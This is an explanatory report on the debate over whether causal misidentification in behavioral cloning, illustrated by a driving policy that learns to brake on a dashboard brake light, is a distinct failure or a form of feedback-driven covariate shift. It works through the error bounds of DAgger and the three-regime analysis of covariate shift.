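# Whether causal misidentification in behavioral cloning is a distinct failure or a form of covariate shift

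## What is the disputed failure, and what are the two explanations?

Behavioral cloning trains a controller by imitation. A computer records what an expert, such as a human driver, observes and does while performing a task. A learning algorithm then fits a rule, called a policy, that predicts the expert's actions from the observations. After training, the policy performs the task in the expert's place. A policy that receives more information sometimes predicts the recorded actions better than one that receives less, yet performs the task worse. There are two competing explanations. One is that the policy treats a by-product of the expert's actions as their cause. The other is that the policy's own actions change the inputs it later receives, which makes the failure an instance of a familiar statistical problem called covariate shift.

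*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the usual illustration, which compares two driving policies with the same neural network design. Policy A receives a camera image that shows the road and the dashboard. Policy B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings well, but only B drives well on the road. The dashboard has an indicator light that comes on when the driver presses the brake, and A has learned to brake when the light is on. B, which cannot use the light, has learned to brake for pedestrians.

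A rule this bad can still score well on recorded driving. Suppose, for illustration, that the recording runs at ten frames a second, the expert brakes once in a minute of driving, for three seconds, and the light lags the pedal by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then right 99.7% of the time. It is wrong in only two of the 600 frames: the first frame of braking, when someone steps into the road, and the first frame after release. When the rule controls the car, however, it never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking could turn it on.

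### Cloning, held-out error and feedback

Engineers normally test a trained model by measuring its prediction error on recordings set aside before training, which is called the held-out error. For a model that classifies X-ray images, this error is a good guide to later performance if the new images come from the same source as the old ones, because the model's output for one patient does not affect the next patient's image. This reasoning does not apply to a policy driving a car, because its actions affect the images it receives. If it steers slightly left, the next image shows the road from slightly further left.

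Covariate shift is a change in how often each input occurs between training and use, while the correct output for each input stays the same. It can have an external cause, as when engineers train a policy on a driver recorded in summer and run it in snow. This report concerns feedback-driven covariate shift, in which the policy's past actions change its later inputs. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, distinguish two routes for this feedback. Past actions can alter the state of the world that the policy observes, or the designer can give the policy its previous action directly as an input. The designer can't always remove the second route, because a controller often needs its past actions to behave smoothly.

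De Haan and colleagues call the brake light a nuisance variable, meaning a part of the observation that doesn't influence the expert's action. A nuisance variable can still correlate with that action. Here, the situation a moment ago and what the driver did then influence both the current state of the light and the driver's next action. They are confounders, variables that make an input and the expert's action correlate by influencing both. The correlation holds as long as the expert drives, including in the held-out recordings. When the policy drives, the light reflects the policy's own last action and gives no independent information about the road.

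The same concerns apply to newer systems. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes cloned policies that map a history of observations to a sequence of actions. It warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once these policies act, because training covers only the states in the demonstrations.

### How quickly mistakes accumulate

The standard mathematical account of this gap predates the causal debate. Let T be the number of steps in a task and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Write J(π) for the total expected cost when policy π is in control, and J(π\*) for the expert's. Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert, measured on the states that the expert visits. The theorem, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state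 it, is

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the T steps at which the policy can make its first mistake. The other comes from the steps that follow, because a first mistake can carry the policy into states the expert never visited. The error rate ε does not bound how often the policy errs in those states, so it may incur the full cost on every remaining step. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the extra cost would be at most Tε.

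The bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost grows with the square of T. An example that Ross and colleagues take from Matti Kääriäinen resembles the brake light example. A learner trains to predict the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but at test time it has to use its own previous output instead. The expected number of mistakes is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2, which is about 284 for an error rate ε of one in a thousand and a sequence of T = 1,000 items. If the correct previous item were always available, the expected number would be one.

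Ross and colleagues also prove a second bound, J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε, which grows only linearly in T. Two things differ. The error rate ε now refers to the states that the learner itself visits. And u is a ceiling on how much extra cost a single wrong action causes if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant. When one mistake ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the linear bound is no better than the quadratic one. (Spencer and colleagues restate the quadratic theorem with ε measured on the learner's states. The original condition, on the expert's states, is the one that corresponds to held-out error.)

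Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to obtain a low error rate on the states the learner itself reaches. It starts as ordinary cloning, in which the expert performs the task and the algorithm fits a policy to the recordings. Then the policy runs, the computer records the states it reaches, and the expert labels each one with the action they would have taken there. The algorithm adds these labelled states to the dataset, fits a new policy to everything collected so far, and repeats the process. *PredActor* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, distinguishes who visits a state from who labels it. The expert does both in cloning, while in DAgger the learner visits the states and the expert labels them.

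The theorem guarantees that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the lowest average error that any available policy could achieve on the states visited during all the rounds. It assumes unlimited samples in each round and a loss function with a mathematically convenient shape. The guarantee is also weak if no available policy can match the expert on those states, because ε then stays high however much the expert labels.

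Ross and colleagues found that DAgger helped where extra expert recordings did not. In a racing game with a track that floats in space, they counted how often the kart fell off per lap. Adding more laps of expert driving, about a thousand frames each, did not reduce the falls because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. In a *Super Mario Bros.* simulator, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so its recordings never covered what to do when pressed up against one. The cloned Mario got stuck there, while policies trained with DAgger learned to get free. Ross and colleagues attribute the cloned policy's failure to missing recovery data, which is plausible. But a habit of repeating the previous action could also have contributed, because the policy's inputs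 included Mario's last six actions and Ross and colleagues report no run without them.

The third test by Ross and colleagues shows that feeding a model its own guesses can help, even when some of them are wrong. The task was to read handwritten words letter by letter. A model that judged each letter separately got 82% of the characters right. Accuracy rose to 83.6% when the model also received the previous letter, with the correct letter supplied during training and its own guess at test time. DAgger raised accuracy to 85.5%. Ross and colleagues point out that the previous guess was only a small part of the input.

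Compounding error does not require a misleading input either. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, cloned experts in simulated mazes after using a causal analysis to remove inputs with spurious correlations. With a four-legged robot, the clone reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, where a successful run takes about 300 steps, and 71.2% in a large one, where it takes about 700. With a humanoid, whose runs took over 1,000 steps, it reached 30.8%. The humanoid is also harder to control, so run length alone doesn't explain its lower rate, but the four-legged robot also did worse in the maze with longer runs. In that maze, it followed the expert's path at first, drifted off partway, and could not get back.

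### The two explanations

The causal explanation is that policy A fails because it relies on the light instead of the pedestrian. Several rules fit the recordings about equally well, including "brake for pedestrians" and "brake when the light is on", and ordinary supervised training does not favor the rule that reflects the expert's reasons. De Haan and colleagues define causal misidentification (also called causal confusion) as the failure of cloned policies through misidentifying the causes of the expert's actions. They accept that the inputs shift, and in their account the shift exposes the mistake, because the correlation between the light and braking breaks down once the expert is gone, while the link between pedestrians and braking survives. They formalize this with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. The natural remedy is an intervention, which here means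 switching the light on or off by hand and watching the driver. The driver's braking does not respond, which rules out the light as a cause. When no expert is available, they test policies that rely on different sets of inputs and keep the set that earns the most reward.

Spencer and colleagues see no need for a separate causal diagnosis. In their example, a car approaches a yellow light. The previous action almost always predicts the current one in the recordings, so the policy comes to depend on it. When the policy drives, it brakes once by mistake, the mistake becomes part of the next input, and the car keeps braking. They attribute the failure to too little data or to a misspecified learner, meaning one whose set of possible policies does not contain the expert's. Some prediction errors are then unavoidable, and they are concentrated in a few situations that feedback makes common. If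 the data were unlimited and covered every situation, every relevant variable were observed, and the learner could represent the expert's policy, plain cloning would recover the expert's behavior whether or not the brake light was visible. Spencer and colleagues therefore correct for the covariate shift itself. They use a simulator to estimate how much more often the learner visits each state than the expert did, and give more weight to recordings from the states it visits more. How much of the shift can be corrected depends on which of three difficulty regimes the problem falls into.

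In both accounts, the failure requires the inputs to change between training and use, and access to past actions is the worst trigger. The accounts differ on what went wrong in training, and therefore on what an engineer should fix. Spencer and colleagues concede that if the expert acts on something the learner cannot observe, the causal account is right that even unlimited data would not fix the clone.

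### Whether it is real, what to call it, and how common it is

Both sides agree that the failure happens. De Haan and colleagues trained one policy to play the video game Pong from the ordinary screen and another from a screen that also displayed the previous action. The second policy had lower error on held-out recordings but earned less reward in play. Spencer and colleagues start from the same observation, that policies given previous actions often do far better on held-out recordings than when controlling the system. They collect reports of this from driving research going back to 2006, where it affected steering, braking and acceleration.

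The open disagreement is about the name, and papers use the terms inconsistently. *PredActor* attributes the weakness of cloning to covariate shift and gives no causal explanation. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses recordings of human gaze to guide training, uses "causal confusion" to mean any attention to irrelevant, non-causal factors. That is broader than the brake-light case, because it would include a policy distracted by a billboard, with no feedback involved. Papers also differ on what counts as a "confounder". De Haan and colleagues apply the word to the previous state and action in the driving example, but Spencer and colleagues reply that these are fully observed and so confound nothing. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) first calls the brake light a confounding variable, then assigns that role to the hazard on the road, which makes the driver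 brake and thereby turns on the light. Some of the dispute is therefore about vocabulary, though the choice between finding the causes and reweighting the data is a practical one.

The two main papers offer little evidence of how often the failure occurs, and neither estimates how many cloned policies in ordinary use fail this way. De Haan and colleagues write that causal misidentification "occurs commonly in natural imitation learning settings", especially when the inputs include history. But they deliberately added the nuisance variables to their own control tasks, and for realistic settings they rely on driving results published by other groups. Spencer and colleagues cloned experts on seven standard control benchmarks, with 25 demonstrations each, and mostly found small gaps between clone and expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the clone scored 3,258 against the expert's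 3,554. The gap was wider on a four-legged robot, at 3,353 against 4,186, with large variation between runs. They conclude that these benchmarks are too easy to expose the problem. They speculate that problems of intermediate difficulty, where cloning falls short but a simulator and the existing demonstrations would be enough, are relatively common in real applications.

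## What does the causal explanation claim?

De Haan and colleagues base the causal explanation on a diagram of how an expert's recordings are produced. They use it to define causal misidentification and to argue that a policy avoids this failure if it responds only to the inputs the expert responds to. Their remedy is to search for those inputs.

### The causal graph

At each moment the expert faces a state X, made up of n variables X₁, …, Xₙ, and takes an action A. In the driving example, one variable could record whether a pedestrian is in the road and another whether the brake light is on. An arrow in the diagram means that one variable influences another. The previous state and action, which de Haan and colleagues group as Z, have arrows to every variable in the current state. The current variables with arrows to the expert's action are causes, and the rest are nuisance variables. The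 learner observes all the current variables but does not know which are causes.

The light and braking are correlated through the arrows from Z. The driver's last action turned the light on, and the pedestrian who prompted that action is usually still in the road, so the driver keeps braking. In a 2018 workshop version of the paper, de Haan and colleagues call nuisance variables "true (not spurious) correlates".

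"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" defines causal misidentification as a policy failing because it is mistaken about the causes of the expert's actions. A policy that gives the brake light some weight and still drives well doesn't meet this definition. The paper calls the pattern in policies A and B, where the one with more information performs worse, a "give-away symptom" of causal misidentification. Much of the later dispute is about whether this pattern can also have other causes.

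"More information" here means more inputs in each frame, not more frames. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in their survey *Causal Machine Learning*, describe the effect as more data making imitation worse, which is a different claim. De Haan and colleagues found that a policy with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to match one without it, or never matched it.

De Haan and colleagues may have added to the confusion over the word "confounder". In a May 2019 preprint, they wrote that the dashboard light "represents a confounder", but they no longer called the light that in the published version.

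### Observing a value and setting it

To make the argument precise, de Haan and colleagues use a functional causal model. This is a causal graph together with one equation for each variable:

Yᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of Yᵢ, Eᵢ).

The function fᵢ computes the variable from its direct causes, and Eᵢ is a random term representing all influences outside the model. The expert's decision rule is one of these equations, with A on the left and its causes on the right.

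An intervention, written do(Y), replaces the equation for Y with a fixed value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill whose flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, the flame no longer depends on either, but how the meat cooks still depends on the flame. In the graph, the arrows into the flame disappear and all the others remain. This assumes that replacing one equation leaves the others unchanged, which Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) call autonomy in *Causal Inference*.

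Observing a value and setting it can lead to very different predictions. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of an espresso machine with a built-in barometer. When the barometer works, its reading is a good guide to the boiler pressure, but breaking it and forcing the needle to zero doesn't change that pressure.

The brake light works the same way. In the example minute of driving described earlier, the driver brakes in 30 of 600 frames and the light lags by one frame. The light is also on in 30 frames, and the driver is braking in 29 of those, so p(brake | light on) is about 97%. If a passenger switched the light on at random moments, the driver would be braking in 5% of them, the same share as in the whole minute, so p(brake | do(light on)) is 5%.

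### The argument from robustness

A policy chooses its action from the whole state, so de Haan and colleagues focus on p(A | do(X)), the distribution of the expert's action when someone sets every state variable by hand. Setting the variables this way removes the arrows from Z to the current state and leaves only the arrows from the causes to the action. The expert then brakes for a pedestrian in the road even if the light is off, and drives on when the road is empty even if the light is on.

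When the policy takes over, the past actions are its own, so it meets different states. De Haan and colleagues treat any such change as an intervention on X, since the expert's decision rule stays the same whichever states come up. The definition of covariate shift also assumes that this rule stays the same. A policy that reproduces p(A | do(X)) in every state would therefore act as the expert would, however often each state occurs. They call this "sufficient" for robustness and claim that only a policy that relies solely on the true causes can achieve it.

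The second claim is harder to establish. It is easy to justify if the policy has to withstand every possible shift, because whenever a policy chooses the wrong action in some state, a shift that makes this state common will expose the mistake. But a policy in control faces only the shift that its own actions produce, and its mistakes in states it never reaches do no harm. The argument therefore does not establish whether a given policy that uses a nuisance variable will fail. De Haan and colleagues were less careful about this in the workshop version, where they wrote that inferring p(A | do(X)) "directly determines robustness to distributional shift".

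A policy can use the right inputs and still learn the wrong rule. For example, it could ignore the dashboard but misjudge a pedestrian very close to the car, because the expert always braked early and the recordings contain no frames with a pedestrian that close.

In an appendix, de Haan and colleagues prove that modeling p(A | do(X)) correctly requires the correct graph. Suppose the learner's model and the expert's give the same distribution for every state and every action. Then the same variables affect the action in both models. A variable affects the action exactly when it has an arrow to it, so the two graphs have the same arrows.

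The proof assumes that both graphs have the general shape described above and that the models agree in all states, including those missing from the recordings. It also assumes faithfulness, which means that whenever two variables are independent in the probabilities, the graph shows it. Without faithfulness, a learner's graph could contain an arrow from the brake light to the action while its equation multiplied the light by zero, and the learner would drive perfectly with the wrong graph. The result shows only that a policy that matches the expert everywhere responds to the same variables as the expert. It doesn't provide a way to find those variables.

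Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, later proved that robustness implies causal knowledge under certain conditions, which is the direction of implication the argument needs. If an agent's regret (how far its expected payoff falls short of the best achievable) stays below a fixed bound across a large set of shifts, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. For small regret, the errors in that model grow in proportion to the regret, and an agent with no regret has the exact model. However, the proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment, such as classifying images. It excludes tasks like driving, in which actions change the states that determine the payoff. The causal model in the theorem also describes the environment, whereas de Haan and colleagues need a model of the expert's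 decisions. The theorem makes their intuition more plausible but does not prove it for cloned policies.

### Misidentification as an effect of shift

De Haan and colleagues introduce causal misidentification as an "effect" of distributional shift, their term for the difference between the states the expert visits and those the learner visits. They call this shift a fundamental problem of imitation learning and do not offer the causal explanation as an alternative to it. They write that mistaking a correlate for a cause would do no harm if the policy met the same distribution of states in use as in training.

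The workshop version's wording is even closer to the critics'. It describes misidentification as "a specific and very problematic manifestation of distributional shift". Three years later, Spencer and colleagues argued against the causal account, calling the gap between held-out error and performance "simply another manifestation of covariate shift".

De Haan and colleagues also make the reverse claim, that the shift problem in imitation learning is "often due to causal misidentification". The brake light example shows that the two claims are compatible. The expert faced a pedestrian with the light off in only one of the 600 frames, and braked. The policy does not brake, so it faces the same combination in the next frame. Reliance on the light explains the first mistake, and feedback explains why a state that lasted a tenth of a second for the expert persists for the policy.

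The word "often" allows for shift with other causes. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper by de Haan and colleagues, read the claim as the stronger one that shift is "primarily caused by" misidentification. Even "often" is stronger than the paper's evidence supports, because that evidence relies on added cues and on driving results from other work.

Two other changes between the versions are relevant to the dispute. The workshop abstract limits the claim to "fixed-capacity policies" trained to the same training error, and the workshop text adds that the failure is neither ordinary overfitting nor difficulty optimizing a model with more inputs. The published abstract says only that access to more information can worsen performance, although the experiments still compare identical networks. The limit on capacity matters because Spencer and colleagues attribute the failure partly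 to learners that cannot represent the expert's policy.

The second change concerns how well recordings can separate causes from correlates. The workshop version calls the two "impossible to distinguish" in the demonstrations, while the published version calls distinguishing them "usually very difficult". The weaker wording is more accurate because the demonstrations can contain a little evidence. If the driver in the example brakes exactly while the pedestrian is in the road, two frames in 600 distinguish the pedestrian from the light.

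De Haan later treated the two camps as working on one problem. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues list Spencer and colleagues among several groups that had discussed the 2019 problem "under various names". They also note that the 2019 work assumes a fully observed state. The critics rely on this assumption when they object that nothing in the 2019 setting is confounded. It also separates the brake-light example from cases in which the expert knows something the learner cannot see.

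### Why recordings are not enough

Some statistical methods are meant to recover a causal graph from recordings alone. The best known, the PC algorithm, checks which variables become independent once others are known. In this graph, a variable counts as a cause of the action if it carries information about the action that is not already in Z.

De Haan and colleagues tried this test on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car must climb a hill. The inputs were the car's position and velocity, which cause the expert's action, and the previous action, a nuisance variable they had added. They measured how much information each input shares with the expert's current action. The two causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action shared 0.654, so the nuisance variable looked more relevant than one of the causes. Once Z was known, the figures fell to 0.013 and 0.019 bits for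 the causes and 0.027 for the previous action. Z contains the previous action, so the true value of that last figure is zero and the 0.027 is estimation error. The figures for the causes are smaller than that error.

The test fails because the car's position and velocity follow exactly from its previous state and action. Nothing in the current state can add to what Z already contains, so the algorithm concludes that the expert responds to nothing. This violates faithfulness, and de Haan and colleagues expect the same violation in most realistic tasks. The frame of the windshield, for instance, never changes from one image to the next. (Their appendix proof is not affected, because it concerns states that someone sets by hand, which no longer depend on Z.)

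The workshop version also ranked the possible graphs by how well each fitted the demonstrations, before any interaction. MountainCar has three inputs and therefore eight graphs. The true graph came second, or first if the ranking favored graphs with fewer causes. On the one-legged Hopper robot, with 14 inputs and 16,384 graphs, the true graph came 743rd. The recordings contained some information about the causes, but far too little to identify them on the larger task. De Haan and colleagues moved this step to an appendix in the published version after finding that the later search nearly always worked as well without it.

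### One network, many policies

The published method begins by training a single network to imitate the expert from any subset of the inputs. A mask G is a list of n ones and zeros. The network computes

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so a zero in the mask blanks out the corresponding input. The network also receives the mask itself, because otherwise a blanked input would look the same as one whose value happens to be zero. During training, the algorithm draws masks at random, with all 2ⁿ equally likely, and adjusts the network to reduce its average error in predicting the expert's actions. The result is one network that contains a policy for every mask. With only a pedestrian and a brake light as inputs there are four, and two of them correspond to policies A and B from the original illustration.

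The last step is to choose a mask. Testing every mask would take too long, so de Haan and colleagues give each input a weight and estimate a mask's quality as the sum of the weights of the inputs it keeps. For Hopper, this means estimating 14 weights and a constant instead of 16,384 separate scores. However, a sum cannot represent two inputs that are useful only in combination. They argue that treating the inputs as independent is justified because the method returns a single mask in the end, but a poor fit could still lead to the wrong one.

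They propose two ways of scoring masks. The first, policy execution, needs no expert. The algorithm draws a mask, runs the corresponding policy for one episode, and records the total reward. It then refits the weights to all results so far and draws the next mask, favoring masks with higher estimated scores. After a set number of episodes, it returns the mask with the highest estimated score.

The second way is to query the expert. The algorithm runs a mixture of the policies, collects the states they reach, and measures how much the policies disagree in each one. The expert says what they would do in the states with the most disagreement, and the algorithm scores masks by how well their policies predict these answers. In the driving example, the policies would disagree strongly on a frame with a pedestrian in the road and the light off. The policy that sees only the pedestrian brakes and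 the policy that sees only the light does not, so a single answer from the expert is enough to tell them apart.

Neither procedure switches the light on or off. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge in the workshop version that this may be impossible in practice, and they offer interaction with the environment as an indirect substitute. It works because the trial policies reach combinations of inputs that are rare or absent in the expert's recordings. Policy execution is the looser substitute of the two because it selects whichever mask earns the most reward, and a high reward does not prove that the expert used the inputs that mask keeps. It also requires a reward signal, which ordinary cloning does not. On MountainCar and Hopper, de Haan and colleagues could confirm that the method had found the true causes because they knew which inputs they had added.

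Masks can separate causes from nuisance variables only if each input represents one thing. With camera images, a single number may mix the pedestrian with the light. For video games, de Haan and colleagues therefore first trained a separate network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers that vary as independently as possible. To test how much this separation matters, they mixed the three MountainCar inputs with a rotation. The reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy execution and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

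### How the method differs from DAgger

Like DAgger, the expert-query version runs learned policies and asks the expert about the states they reach. DAgger then retrains the policy on the expert's answers, but De Haan and colleagues leave the trained network unchanged and use the answers only to choose among the policies it already contains. In the workshop version, they describe their aim as robustness to shift, whereas DAgger tries to reduce it.

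Choosing among existing policies takes far less information than learning new behavior. With the added cue present, DAgger needed many more queries than the causal method to reach similar rewards, with hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. Spencer and colleagues accept that the causal method can be much more efficient than DAgger, but object that it still needs an expert to answer questions. Their objection applies only to the version that queries an expert.

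Choosing the best mask is efficient, but it adds no demonstrations to those that every policy in the network learned from. If the expert never had to recover from a mistake, as in the racing game, DAgger can supply examples of recovery but the right mask cannot.

Both versions could also be hard to use outside a simulator. Another NeurIPS reviewer noted that putting an expert into an arbitrary state is impractical, and that people may struggle to say what they would do in a situation presented without context. The reviewer also asked whether running the trial policies would be safe. De Haan and colleagues had suggested policy execution partly because a human driver cannot be asked to enter dangerous situations, but it puts a car controlled by an untested policy into those same situations.

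## Why do critics call it ordinary covariate shift?

Spencer and colleagues think the search for causes is unnecessary because ordinary supervised learning already targets the right rule. Four of the five authors worked at Aurora, a company that develops self-driving vehicles. Two of them, Arun Venkatraman and Sanjiban Choudhury, presented the argument at a workshop in July 2020, and the paper followed in 2021. Its subtitle changed from "Confusion on Causality and Covariate Shift" to "The Three Regimes of Covariate Shift", shifting the emphasis from the dispute to a classification of imitation problems by difficulty.

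Their argument has four premises:

1. In the setting that de Haan and colleagues describe, nothing that influences the expert's action is hidden. The supposed confounder, the previous state and action, is in the recordings.
2. If a learner observes every relevant variable, can represent the expert's policy, and has unlimited data that cover every situation, cloning recovers that policy.
3. Cloned policies fail anyway, so at least one of these conditions does not hold. The likely culprits are limited data, a misspecified learner, or both.
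4. Such a learner makes some errors, and they are not spread evenly. It comes to rely on inputs that predict the expert's action well but that its own actions will change once it is in control.

They conclude that the failure is feedback-driven covariate shift and that engineers should measure the shift and correct for it.

### Is anything confounded?

The first premise is a reply to de Haan and colleagues, who called the previous state and action, Z, a confounder. Spencer and colleagues apply a textbook test. The state s and the action a are unconfounded exactly when

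P(a | do(s)) = P(a | s),

meaning that the association in the recordings equals the one a controlled experiment would find if it set the state at random.

The result of this test depends on whether s stands for one variable or the whole state. The brake light alone fails the test, because the driver is usually braking when the light is on but would not respond if a passenger switched it on at random. The whole state passes because, in the causal graph, Z influences the action only through the current state, so Z makes no further difference once that state is fixed. For example, when a pedestrian is in the road and the light is off, the driver brakes whether the situation arose by itself or someone arranged it.

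The critics are right that the causal notation does not give cloning a new target. A cloned policy receives the whole state, so in de Haan and colleagues' own graph, their target distribution, p(A | do(X)), equals p(A | X), which supervised learning already estimates.

The critics' reason, that Z is fully observed, is less precise than their test. Researchers who record every patient's age can still mistake an effect of age for an effect of a drug if they leave age out of the analysis. Confounding depends on whether the policy's inputs make the common cause irrelevant. Suppose a pedestrian steps behind a parked van and the driver, who remembers them, slows down. The recordings contain the earlier frames, but a policy that receives only the current frame lacks the information the driver used, so its input and the driver's action are confounded. History conditioning would solve this problem,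 but it would also give the policy access to its own past actions.

The critics also softened their conclusion. In the abstract of the 2020 talk, Spencer and colleagues wrote that neither the model nor the experiments showed any causal confounding, and that confounding therefore could not explain the results. In the 2021 paper they wrote that they had "failed to find true confounders" in the experimental setups. Neither version addresses whether a policy can be mistaken about causes without confounding. It can under de Haan and colleagues' definition, which depends on whether the policy relies on the wrong inputs. A policy that brakes in response to the light meets that definition even if every variable is observed. The objection therefore applies to the word "confounder" and the formal motivation, but not to the observation that policy A uses the wrong input.

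### What full support asks of an expert

The second premise is a standard statistical result. Spencer and colleagues cite a similar proof by Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, who showed that an expert is always imitable when expert and learner share a policy space. Spencer and colleagues' version requires full support, meaning that every possible state occurs in the recordings with positive frequency.

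The example minute of driving meets this condition if a state consists only of whether a pedestrian is in the road and whether the light is on. All four combinations occur in the 600 frames: 569 have neither, 29 have both, one has only the pedestrian, and one has only the light. An hour of similar driving would contain 36,000 frames, including 120 with only one of the two. With unlimited data, a learner that could represent the expert's rule would find that braking depends on whether a pedestrian is in the road.

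The condition fails once the state also includes the car's speed and its distance from the pedestrian, as a realistic state would. A competent driver never arrives five meters from a pedestrian at full speed, so no amount of recording will show what to do there. Better drivers make this worse because they stay closer to the same safe path. That is why extra laps of expert driving did not help in the racing game of Ross and colleagues. Simulated benchmarks can be even narrower, because if both the expert and the simulator are deterministic, every run from the same starting point produces the same recording.

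Part of the critics' conclusion holds even without full support. Suppose a learner makes no errors on the states the expert visits. It then takes the expert's action at every step, so it never leaves those states, and how it would act elsewhere doesn't affect its performance. The bound from Ross and colleagues gives the same result, since T²ε is zero when ε is zero. The rule "brake when the light is on" has nonzero error because it is wrong whenever braking begins. With unlimited data, a learner that can represent the expert's policy would therefore reject the rule, even if the recordings never showed a near-collision.

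This defense covers performance only under the conditions of the recordings. If a gust of wind or another driver pushes the car into a state the expert never visited, two policies that match on the recordings can behave differently, and the recordings give no basis for choosing between them. De Haan and colleagues wanted a policy that would withstand any shift in the states, which is a stronger requirement. Knowing what the expert responds to could help meet it, because that information favors one way of extending the rule beyond the data. Real learners also make errors, and a single error can carry them outside the recordings. Lack of coverage is a separate cause of failure from limited data and misspecification. Spencer and colleagues leave it out when they name the causes of the failure, but they use it to define their hardest regime.

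### Limited data or a limited learner

The third premise requires an explanation of why policies A and B differ, and misspecification alone does not provide one. Both policies use the same network design, so A's network could have ignored the dashboard and driven as well as B does, but training selected a different policy. Limited data could produce this result by chance, because a small set of recordings may contain too few frames in which the light does not match whether a pedestrian is present.

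Misspecification can systematically lead training to select the wrong cause. Suppose the network's vision is too coarse to recognize pedestrians reliably, so that the best pedestrian rule it can represent is wrong in 1% of frames, spread evenly over all kinds of frame. The light rule is wrong in two frames out of 600, or 0.33%. If these are the only two options, training will select the light rule, and more data of the same kind will make that choice more certain. On the road, the pedestrian rule's mistakes mostly last a single frame, but the light rule never makes the car brake.

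Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, turned this reasoning into a condition for copycat behavior, in which a policy mostly repeats its previous action. One of them was Dinesh Jayaraman, a co-author of the 2019 causal paper. They call a frame a changepoint if past actions do not predict what the expert does next. Let ε_CP be the fraction of such frames, and let θ^R be the policy that earns the most reward among those the learner can represent. Training will prefer the copycat if

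error(θ^R) > ε_CP,

where the error is the best policy's error on the expert's recordings. In the driving example, this compares 1% with 0.33%.

Wen and colleagues give several reasons why the best available policy may fit the recordings imperfectly, including noisy demonstrations, difficult optimization and a mismatch between the expert and the class of models. They assume plenty of data and no overfitting, so the condition applies to held-out error too. They admit that the argument is not fully rigorous, because some other policy could have both a lower error and a higher reward than the copycat. The argument still supports the critics' view that a learner with ample data can fail because it cannot fit the expert well enough.

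The critics offer a mechanism for the fourth premise but no measurements. Spencer and colleagues trace the harm to strong feedback loops. They say it is hard to formalize why inputs that reveal the previous action are the worst, because in any interesting task actions affect the states that follow. They don't report how a cloned policy's errors were distributed across inputs. Wen and colleagues measured this in a driving simulator. A policy that saw past frames made larger errors at changepoints than one that saw only the current frame, and smaller errors everywhere else.

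That result fits both accounts. Critics can say that errors collect in the frames that feedback makes common, while De Haan and colleagues can say that the policy relies on past actions instead of on the traffic. The two descriptions differ mainly in which causal facts they mention. An engineer has to know that the policy's actions influence an input to know that it feeds back, and that the expert's action does not depend on the input to call it a nuisance variable.

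### Three regimes of difficulty

Spencer and colleagues noticed that cloning often works well in practice even though its error can grow with the square of the task's length. To explain this, they divide imitation problems into three regimes, which they illustrate with a drone learning to fly through a forest. The regimes differ in whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and in the density ratio, which is how much more often the learner visits a state than the expert did. They assume unlimited data throughout.

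| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert? | Largest density ratio | Extra cost of plain cloning | Recommended remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | No condition | Zero, once ε reaches zero | More data and a broader class of policies |
| Goldilocks | No | At most C | At most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε | A simulator and the existing demonstrations |
| Hard | No | Unbounded | Up to T²ε | An expert who labels the states the learner reaches |

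In the easy regime, the learner can reduce its error to zero and match the expert's behavior. In the hard regime, the drone may fly into parts of the forest the expert never entered, and the recordings do not show how to get out. The learner cannot match the expert in this regime, so some error is unavoidable. The critics agree with Ross and colleagues that only repeated access to the expert then keeps errors from compounding.

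The Goldilocks regime, named for being neither too easy nor too hard, is the new part of the classification. The learner cannot copy the expert perfectly, but the expert has visited every state the learner will reach, if only rarely. For plain cloning, the theorem is

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + min(TCuε, T²ε).

As in the earlier bounds, ε is measured on the expert's states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert then takes over.

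The proof uses the fact that J(π) − J(π\*) equals the sum, over all T steps, of the extra cost of the learner's action when the expert handles everything after it. This extra cost is zero where the learner and expert agree and at most u where they disagree. They disagree with probability ε on the expert's states. No state is more than C times as common for the learner as for the expert, so they disagree with probability at most Cε on the learner's states. Each step therefore adds at most Cuε, for a total of at most TCuε. The older limit of T²ε also holds, because no step can cost more than 1.

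In the brake light example, the expert saw a pedestrian with the light off in one frame. A policy that follows the light never brakes, so if the pedestrian stays in the road for three seconds whatever the car does, the policy sees this combination in 30 frames, and C is 30. If each frame in which the policy and the driver would act differently counts as one error, u is 1. With T = 600 and ε = 2/600, the Goldilocks bound is 60 errors, and the true number is 30. The older bound is 1,200, twice the number of frames in the recording.

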